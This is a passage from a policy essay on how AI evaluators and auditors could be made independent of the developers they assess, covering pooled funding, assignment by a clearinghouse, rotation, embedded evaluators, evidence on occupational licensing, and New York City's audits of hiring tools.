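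The best-known AI evaluators also differ from the worst firms in Gujarat. They are mostly research groups whose staff care about the risks, and nobody has shown that they invent results. A more plausible danger is what happened in Florida, where a reviewer did some real work but left out the part that mattered. An evaluator might agree to test only the risks the developer suggests, or accept three days of access when the job needs three weeks, and still write a report in which every statement is true.

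### What the developer controls

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, says its members bring in outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". The developer normally makes that judgement. The Forum accepts that good assessors need independent judgement, and it gives practical reasons for flexibility, including a shortage of organisations that can do the work securely and a lack of technical standards. Those reasons are real, but the flexibility also lets the developer decide how thorough an assessment will be.

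Developers have control over evaluators through access as well as money. METR takes no money from frontier developers, but it cannot examine an unreleased model unless the developer grants access. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may not be invited back, which could matter more to a research group than losing a fee.

When a reader compared assessors to Enron's auditors, Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, agreed that the tension was concerning. He wrote that Redwood was mostly free of it because losing its official relationships with developers would be "by no means an existential threat". This independence is valuable, but an organisation that can manage without access will sometimes have to judge a developer without seeing the best evidence.

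Shlegeris also describes a dilemma that assessors face when a developer withholds information. If they make their best guess, a developer with a bad result is better off hiding it. If they assume the worst, the report may be wrong and the developer can dismiss it. The website AI Lab Watch once gave Google a poor security rating because the company had disclosed little, which made the rating less credible to some people at Google DeepMind. Making access a legal right would solve this, because assessors would seldom have to choose. Illinois gives auditors that right for its yearly compliance audits, though it still lets the developer pick the auditor.

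### Pooled funding

Developers could pay into a common fund instead of paying their evaluators directly. If ten developers each needed four audits or tests a year, and each audit or test cost $1 million, the fund would need $40 million a year. That would be 0.8 per cent of the developers' combined revenue if each only just met the Illinois revenue threshold of $500 million, and less if they earned more. The fund could charge the largest companies most.

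The money would still come from the industry, but this matters less than who decides where it goes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, but those companies do not choose their inspectors.

Whoever runs the fund should set the minimum scope of each audit before agreeing on a price. Otherwise the fund might repeat the mistake in Florida by buying the cheapest version. Pooled funding would help commercial evaluators most, because they need the income, but it would do nothing about access. If developers could still choose among the evaluators the fund pays, they could look for a lenient one.

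### Assignment by a public body

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a neutral federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers and assign auditors to audits. This resembles the Gujarat system, with accreditation added. Accreditation matters because a developer that cannot refuse an auditor needs some assurance that the auditor is competent. A personal licence could serve the same purpose by determining who may lead an assigned audit.

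The fees would be voluntary, however. Developers that already welcome scrutiny would probably join, while those that want an easy auditor could stay out. The plants in Gujarat could not opt out of the new system. A clearinghouse could start with volunteers to learn how assignment works, but it could not constrain the developers that most need it until the law required them to join.

The Federation also argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies more open to partisan influence. Partly for this reason, it prefers private auditors under federal oversight to testing by the agencies. But officials who could influence a test could also arrange for a favoured company to get a friendly auditor. A public draw from a list of suitable auditors would make that harder.

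The list might be very short. If five organisations could do a job and conflicts of interest excluded two, the draw would have three names, or two if the developer rejected one on security grounds. The developer should have to give the clearinghouse written reasons for any rejection, and the clearinghouse could overrule it. Even with two names, the developer would not know in advance which auditor it would get, so an auditor would gain less from a reputation for leniency.

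Evidence reviews are easier to assign than model tests because a reviewer can start with the developer's documents, while a tester may need weeks to learn the developer's systems. The clearinghouse could therefore draw a new reviewer every year and keep testers for longer. Duflo and colleagues similarly suggest terms of more than a year when an auditor has a lot to learn about a client.

### Rotation and embedded evaluators

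Rotation is the easiest reform to adopt, since it only requires the developer to change evaluators every few years. A new evaluator can question what the last one took for granted. But Gujarat had a three-year limit and its auditors still filed false reports. When clients choose their own auditors, an auditor about to leave one client still benefits from seeming lenient to the next. Rotation works better when someone other than the client chooses the auditor.

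A strict limit on how long an organisation can audit the same developer is also a particular problem in a small field. If only five organisations can test frontier models, and two of them know a developer's systems well, the limit might force out both and leave the work to people who have to learn those systems from the start. A regulator could instead rotate the person who leads the audit and signs the report, and let the organisation stay on. American accounting rules require similar rotation for the lead partner on a public company's audit.

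Embedded evaluators work inside the developer for months, so they can see tests that the company never reports and question the people who ran them. This would help with omissions like the Florida reviewer's, because an embedded evaluator can notice that nobody has checked an important risk. Embedding several organisations at once, as evaluators requested in their letter of September 2026, would make it harder for a developer to keep a problem quiet by persuading one of them.

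The letter's financial conditions would reduce the pressure from money, but evaluators who share an office with a developer's staff for a year also become friends with them, and some will hope for a job there. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission faces this risk with the resident inspectors it stations at nuclear power plants. It employs the inspectors itself and limits how long they can stay at one site. AI evaluators would need a shorter limit, perhaps two years, and a ban on joining the developer for some time afterwards.

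A developer should not be able to choose its embedded evaluators or remove them for asking difficult questions. A public body could select the organisations, pay them from the common fund and require the developer to justify any removal. The evaluators would still rely on the developer's staff for explanations, as the chemical plant auditors would have done under EPA's rule. But the person leading the work would not depend on the developer for the job or the next contract.

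## Evidence on whether licensing improves quality

An auditor who does not depend on the developer for the next contract has less reason to hide a fault, but may still be unable to find it. Licensing is supposed to make auditors better at finding faults. Economists have studied whether licensing improves the quality of work in many occupations, and New York City is an example of what can happen when a law requires AI audits but does not require auditors to hold a credential.

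### Two accounts of licensing

*Efficiency of Occupational Licensing during the Gilded and Progressive Eras* describes the two explanations economists usually give for licensing laws. Licensing may help customers who cannot tell for themselves who is competent, or it may keep competitors out so that people already in the occupation can charge more.

Suppose a thorough AI audit costs $1 million, a careless one costs $300,000, and buyers cannot tell the two reports apart. Buyers will not pay $1 million for an audit that may be worth far less, so thorough auditors lose money and leave the market. In 1970, George Akerlof described this process in the market for used cars. A licence can prevent it by keeping careless auditors out, provided that the entry requirements identify them.

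AI audits seem to fit this account well. The reader of an audit report sees only its conclusions, and a fault the auditor missed may not cause harm for years, whereas a homeowner soon knows whether a plumber has fixed a leak. Outsiders can rarely repeat an audit because, as the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* points out, AI developers seldom give access to their software.

The argument that licensing helps buyers who cannot judge auditors assumes that the buyer wants a good audit, but a developer may not. The people a dangerous model could hurt do not buy the audit and have no say in what it covers. Economists call such harm to third parties an externality. It is a better argument for licensing AI auditors than the buyer's ignorance, since a developer that wants a lenient audit will still want one after learning more about auditors. But a developer could still choose a lenient auditor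 who holds a licence, as factories in Gujarat chose lenient auditors who were certified.

### What anyone knows about engineers

NCEES's *Why Licensure Matters* states that licensure "provides public protection", but no study appears to have isolated the effect of the PE licence on safety. The Institute for Justice's *Appendix C* lists 29 studies of licensing and the quality of work, covering dentists, teachers, pilots, florists and others, but not engineers. By the institute's classification, five found that licensing improved quality, three found that it reduced quality, twelve found no effect, and nine had mixed results. The institute campaigns against licensing, and some of the studies use weak measures of quality, such as Yelp ratings for barbers.

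NSPE complains in *Report Frames Licensing National Burden* that critics of licensing often sweep engineering into a "one size fits all approach". The complaint is reasonable, because a bad bridge can kill people who never hired the engineer, a risk that does not arise in licensed trades such as floristry. This is a reason to study engineers separately, but it does not show that their licence works.

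The evidence on engineers consists mostly of individual cases. According to the ASCE Texas Section's *Catalysts for Regulation and Licensure in Engineering in the United States*, after Wyoming's 1907 licensing law, the state engineer reported a change "in the character of maps and plans" filed. He had championed the law, and nobody compared Wyoming's maps with those of a state without such a law.

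Machine Design's *Engineering Licensing-Exemptions Put the Public at Unnecessary Risk* (2022) lists disasters at organisations that did not have to put licensed engineers in charge, including the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the Deepwater Horizon blowout and the Merrimack Valley gas explosions. The list is weak evidence that licensing prevents disasters. Some estimates put the share of engineers working under an exemption at 80 per cent. If that is right, about 80 per cent of disasters would happen at exempt organisations even if licensing made no difference.

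Other disasters happened under licensed engineers. On the morning the Florida footbridge fell, the PE in charge assured officials that the cracks were not a safety problem. NSPE says in a course description that the engineer was so confident and persuasive that nobody pushed to close the road. The engineer's licence may have made that mistake harder to challenge, although an unlicensed engineer could have been just as persuasive.

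The effect of licensing on engineering quality would be difficult to study because every state licenses engineers, which leaves no unlicensed state to compare, and because serious failures are rare and have several causes. Pay data would not show whether licensing improves quality, since licensed engineers might earn more because they are better or because they are scarce. If states end their licensing exemptions for gas utilities in different years, researchers could compare accident rates before and after each change, but they might need decades of data to see a difference.

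### Midwives and maternal deaths

The best evidence in favour of licensing comes from midwifery in the early twentieth century. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown et al., 2020) uses records from 1900 to 1940, when 22 American states began to require midwives to have a licence. It compares changes in maternal deaths over the same years between states that had adopted a licensing law and states that had not.

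Licensing midwives reduced maternal deaths by 7 to 8 per cent, or nearly 50 deaths per 100,000 births, from an average of 648. Midwives attended about 40 per cent of births before the First World War. If only the mothers they attended benefited, and the laws did not change how many births midwives attended, deaths among those mothers fell by about 18 per cent.

Anderson and colleagues tested whether hygiene was improving anyway in the states that passed these laws by looking at deaths from blood poisoning and tetanus unrelated to childbirth. Better general hygiene should have reduced those deaths too, but they did not fall with the midwifery laws. The main result also held after allowing each state its own long-term trend. A later study, *Long-Term Health Benefits of Occupational Licensing* (2023), links being born under a midwifery law to 2.5 per cent lower cumulative mortality, using American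 death records from 1979 to 2020.

The setting was unusually good for research because the market had been wholly unregulated and most women gave birth at home with one attendant, so a death could be connected to that person's work. A licence would likewise be the first entry requirement for AI auditors, but a disaster would be harder to connect to one auditor because it might result from the combined work of developers, auditors and users.

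Midwives could also learn a few things that saved lives, such as keeping clean and calling a doctor when labour went wrong. AI auditors have fewer proven practices to learn. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, note that most approaches to evaluating AI lack empirical evidence that they are effective. They tried their own method on two systems and interviewed six experts, and they call this early validation. A licence that required auditors to learn an untested method might not improve their audits.

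Neither economic account fully explains the midwifery laws. Doctors campaigned for restrictions on midwives, and some wanted to abolish midwifery, though studies at the time found that mothers attended by doctors died at higher rates than those attended by trained midwives. Many midwives were Black or foreign-born and had little political power to resist. The laws seem to have saved lives even though the midwives' commercial rivals had pushed for them.

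### An extra year for accountants

Evidence from accounting concerns a different change, making an existing licence harder to get. American states raised the university study required of certified public accountants (CPAs) from 120 credit hours to 150, in effect adding a fifth year. Because states did this at different times, *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (Barrios, 2021) could compare accountants who qualified under the new rule with those who did not have to meet it.

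American Experiment's *Study finds increasing licensing requirements does not improve the quality of services* quotes Barrios's finding that the rule reduced the number of first-time candidates for the CPA examination by 15 per cent. The rule deterred strong candidates as well as weak ones. Accountants who qualified under it did no better than those who qualified without it on labour-market measures of quality, such as speed of promotion. The two groups also left public accounting at similar rates and wrote about equally well.

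None of these measures shows directly whether someone's audits are good, because a firm may promote people who please clients. The study also doesn't show whether the CPA licence itself is useful, since both groups had to qualify for it. Still, it is a reason to be wary of adding years of study because they sound rigorous. According to Chicago Booth's *Have We Been Overtraining Accountants*, at least half of states are creating routes that let experience replace some of the coursework.

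### Gains and losses across many occupations

Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, tried to add up the benefits and costs of licensing. They studied occupations that only some states license. Texas, for example, licenses opticians, but Louisiana does not. They used national survey data collected since 2015 to compare similar workers, adjusting for differences between states and between occupations.

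"A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States" estimates that moving an occupation from unlicensed to fully licensed raises wages by 15 per cent and hours per worker by 3 per cent, but reduces employment by 29 per cent. The total benefit to workers and customers from the occupation falls by about 12 per cent. Workers bear 70 per cent of this loss because their higher wages cover only about 60 per cent of the cost of the required training. Customers value licensed workers more, which offsets about 80 per cent of the rise in prices.

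*Analyzing the extent and influence of occupational licensing on the labor market* uses a national survey and finds that licensing is associated with about 18 per cent higher wages, and government certification with a much smaller difference in pay. This would be expected if licensing raises pay partly by keeping other people out, though licensed workers may also differ in ways the survey did not measure.

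Kleiner and Soltas's estimate of the loss does not easily apply to AI auditors. They measure the benefit of a licence by how much more customers will pay, and assume that the work does not affect anyone else. They admit that this method could miss an important benefit in construction, where passers-by bear some of the risk. The same method would miss most of the benefit of a good AI audit, because a developer might pay nothing extra for an auditor who is more likely to find a dangerous fault, even though the public would gain a great deal.

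Their result is also weak evidence about occupations that every state licenses, such as medicine, or that none does, such as waiting tables. When they extrapolated to these occupations, they estimated that customers would value licensed workers 50 per cent more in those that every state licenses and no more in those that none does. No state licenses AI auditors, but states have had hardly any time to consider it, whereas they have had a long time to consider licensing waiters. The estimate of no benefit therefore does not show that a licence for AI auditors would be worthless.

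### New York's audits without a credential

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year. The auditor calculates impact ratios, which compare selection rates by sex and race. The employer must publish the results and tell applicants about the tool.

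New York City's Local Law 144 requires an "impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" of automated employment decision tools, but it does not require the auditor to pass an examination or have any experience. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

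*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that, soon after the law took effect, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The students could not tell whether the other employers had broken the law, because some may not have used such tools and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people involved in the audits. Auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and the vendors that made the tools. Interviewees also disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

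In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review that called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city's enforcement department had found one possible breach among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found 17. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department also reviewed the bias audits themselves poorly. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

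### Which of these faults a licence could have corrected

Most of the problems with New York City's law on automated hiring tools were unrelated to auditors' skill. The draft law at first covered most of these tools, but the city narrowed it late in the drafting, according to SHRM's *New York City AI Law*. Employers then decided whether the law applied to them. Licensing auditors would make no difference at employers that decided they were exempt, because they would not hire an auditor.

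The law also does not require employers to act on a disparity that an audit finds, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out, though other discrimination laws still apply. The city struggled to find violations where employers had disclosed nothing, according to the comptroller's summary on the website 100 Percent Bronx (2025). A licensing board could have helped a little by making auditors file every report with the city. The city would then have known which employers had bought an audit, but it still could not have told from the reports which other employers were required to get one.

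The evidence on the audits' content is more mixed. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined 116 published audits and judged them incomplete evaluations of bias. One reason is that the law requires so little. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), a study of Barcelona's public employment agency, shows what an audit that meets only the legal minimum can miss. Women were 51.5 per cent of the people registered with the agency and 49.8 per cent of those hired, an impact ratio of about 0.93, which would not be flagged as a problem. But among candidates for full-time jobs, the ratio between the sexes' shortlisting rates was 0.758, and there were salary gaps within 15 of 20 sectors.

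A better auditor might look for such gaps without being told to. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes a team that went further, adding criteria from its own work on ethical risks. But an employer that only wants to comply can hire a cheaper auditor, who could also be licensed, to calculate the required ratios and nothing else. The city would have to raise the legal minimum to prevent this.

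A licence would have been most useful where the auditor had to exercise judgement. Suppose a tool selects 3 of the 30 applicants in a small group, or 10 per cent, and 12 per cent of those in the largest group. The impact ratio is 0.83, just above the four-fifths level. If the tool had selected one fewer person from the small group, the ratio would have been 0.56. A competent auditor would tell the reader that the result depends on a single applicant. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025), written by two people who work for an audit firm, lists the reliability of data among the law's unsolved problems. An examination could test whether auditors recognise unreliable data, and a board could discipline those who sign anyway. A licence would also have settled, at least legally, who counted as a legitimate auditor.

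Licensing would not have given auditors the data they lacked, because they would still have needed a legal right to it. It could also have made matters worse by raising the price of audits that many employers were already avoiding.

### Fewer auditors, and which ones

Kleiner and Soltas's figures can be used to estimate roughly how much better licensed AI auditors would have to be to make up for there being fewer of them. Suppose 100 auditors each find 60 per cent of the faults in the systems they examine. If licensing reduced their number by 29 per cent and those who remained worked 3 per cent longer, together they could do about 73 per cent as much work. They would have to find 82 per cent of the faults in each system to find as many in total as before. This calculation treats all faults as equally important, and licensing would be more useful if it mainly helped auditors find the most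 dangerous ones.

The largest developers in Illinois must buy an audit every year, so a shortage of auditors would not necessarily reduce the number of audits there. These developers would pay more, or get hurried work from auditors with too many clients. The shortage could last, since there might be only enough supervised places on frontier audits to train 30 to 60 new auditors in five years. Organisations that buy audits voluntarily, such as a hospital checking a diagnostic tool, would be the most likely to go without.

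People without savings would have particular trouble qualifying. Sutherland (2023), in *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor*, found that under the 150-hour rule for accountants, entry fell 13 per cent more among minority candidates than among others. Evidence on parents' incomes and financial aid suggests that the cost of the extra year of study was an important reason. Two years of poorly paid supervised audits could have the same effect on AI auditors, so a state that required them should pay trainees properly.

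The entry rules would also determine which profession gets the work. Carrie Kostelec of the American Institute of CPAs told the Journal of Accountancy that accountants are "really well positioned" to provide assurance about AI because of their credibility and skills. They do have useful habits of independence and documentation. But a state that gave existing CPAs an easy route to the licence and required everyone else to start from the beginning would favour accountants over researchers who have spent years testing models.

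A broad licence would also shut out useful amateurs. The students who searched for New York's missing audit reports, for example, would not have qualified. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) looks for bias in everyday activities, which audits of hiring and child protection tools leave out, and examines which cases ordinary participants think matter most. Few of those participants would sit an exam before taking part.

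### A study that could measure the effect

A state could test whether licensed auditors do better work than unlicensed ones before it requires anyone to use them. Researchers would plant ten faults in each of several AI systems, as in the practical examination, then have licensed and unlicensed teams audit every system. All the teams would get the same fee, time and access. Graders would read the reports with names and credentials removed, and count the faults found, the false alarms and the reassurances that the evidence did not support.

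The number of teams needed depends on the size of the effect. The following estimates assume that unlicensed teams find 60 per cent of the faults. They also assume that each team's ten searches provide only about as much information as five independent ones, because a good team tends to do well on all ten. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, the study would need about 12 teams in each group if licensed teams find 82 per cent, 29 if they find 75 per cent, and 68 if they find 70 per cent. The field may not have 136 teams available for the study. A smaller study would be acceptable, because an improvement of only ten points would probably not justify losing more than a quarter of the auditors.

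Comparing licensed with unlicensed auditors would show whether licensed auditors are better, but not whether licensing made them better, because the best auditors may be the ones who apply. To find out, the state could allocate places in supervised training by lottery when there are more suitable applicants than places. Researchers would test everyone in the lottery two years later and compare those who won a place with those who didn't, counting winners who dropped out as winners.

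Auditors may also behave differently when a researcher pays them. The study should include a random sample of real audits for which the developer chose and paid the auditor. A new team would repeat each audit on the same version of the system, without seeing the original report or knowing whether the original auditor was licensed. If licensed auditors did well on the planted faults but missed as many faults as unlicensed auditors in the real audits, the state would have more reason to change who hires auditors than to make the licensing examination harder.

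The study would also have to record prices, the number of audits and how many people left the field, because even if each auditor did better work, there could be less protection overall if fewer audits were done. Illinois's audits begin in January 2028 without a licensing requirement, so their first few years would be a good time for the study. Once a state reserves the work for licence holders, it will have no unlicensed auditors to compare them with.
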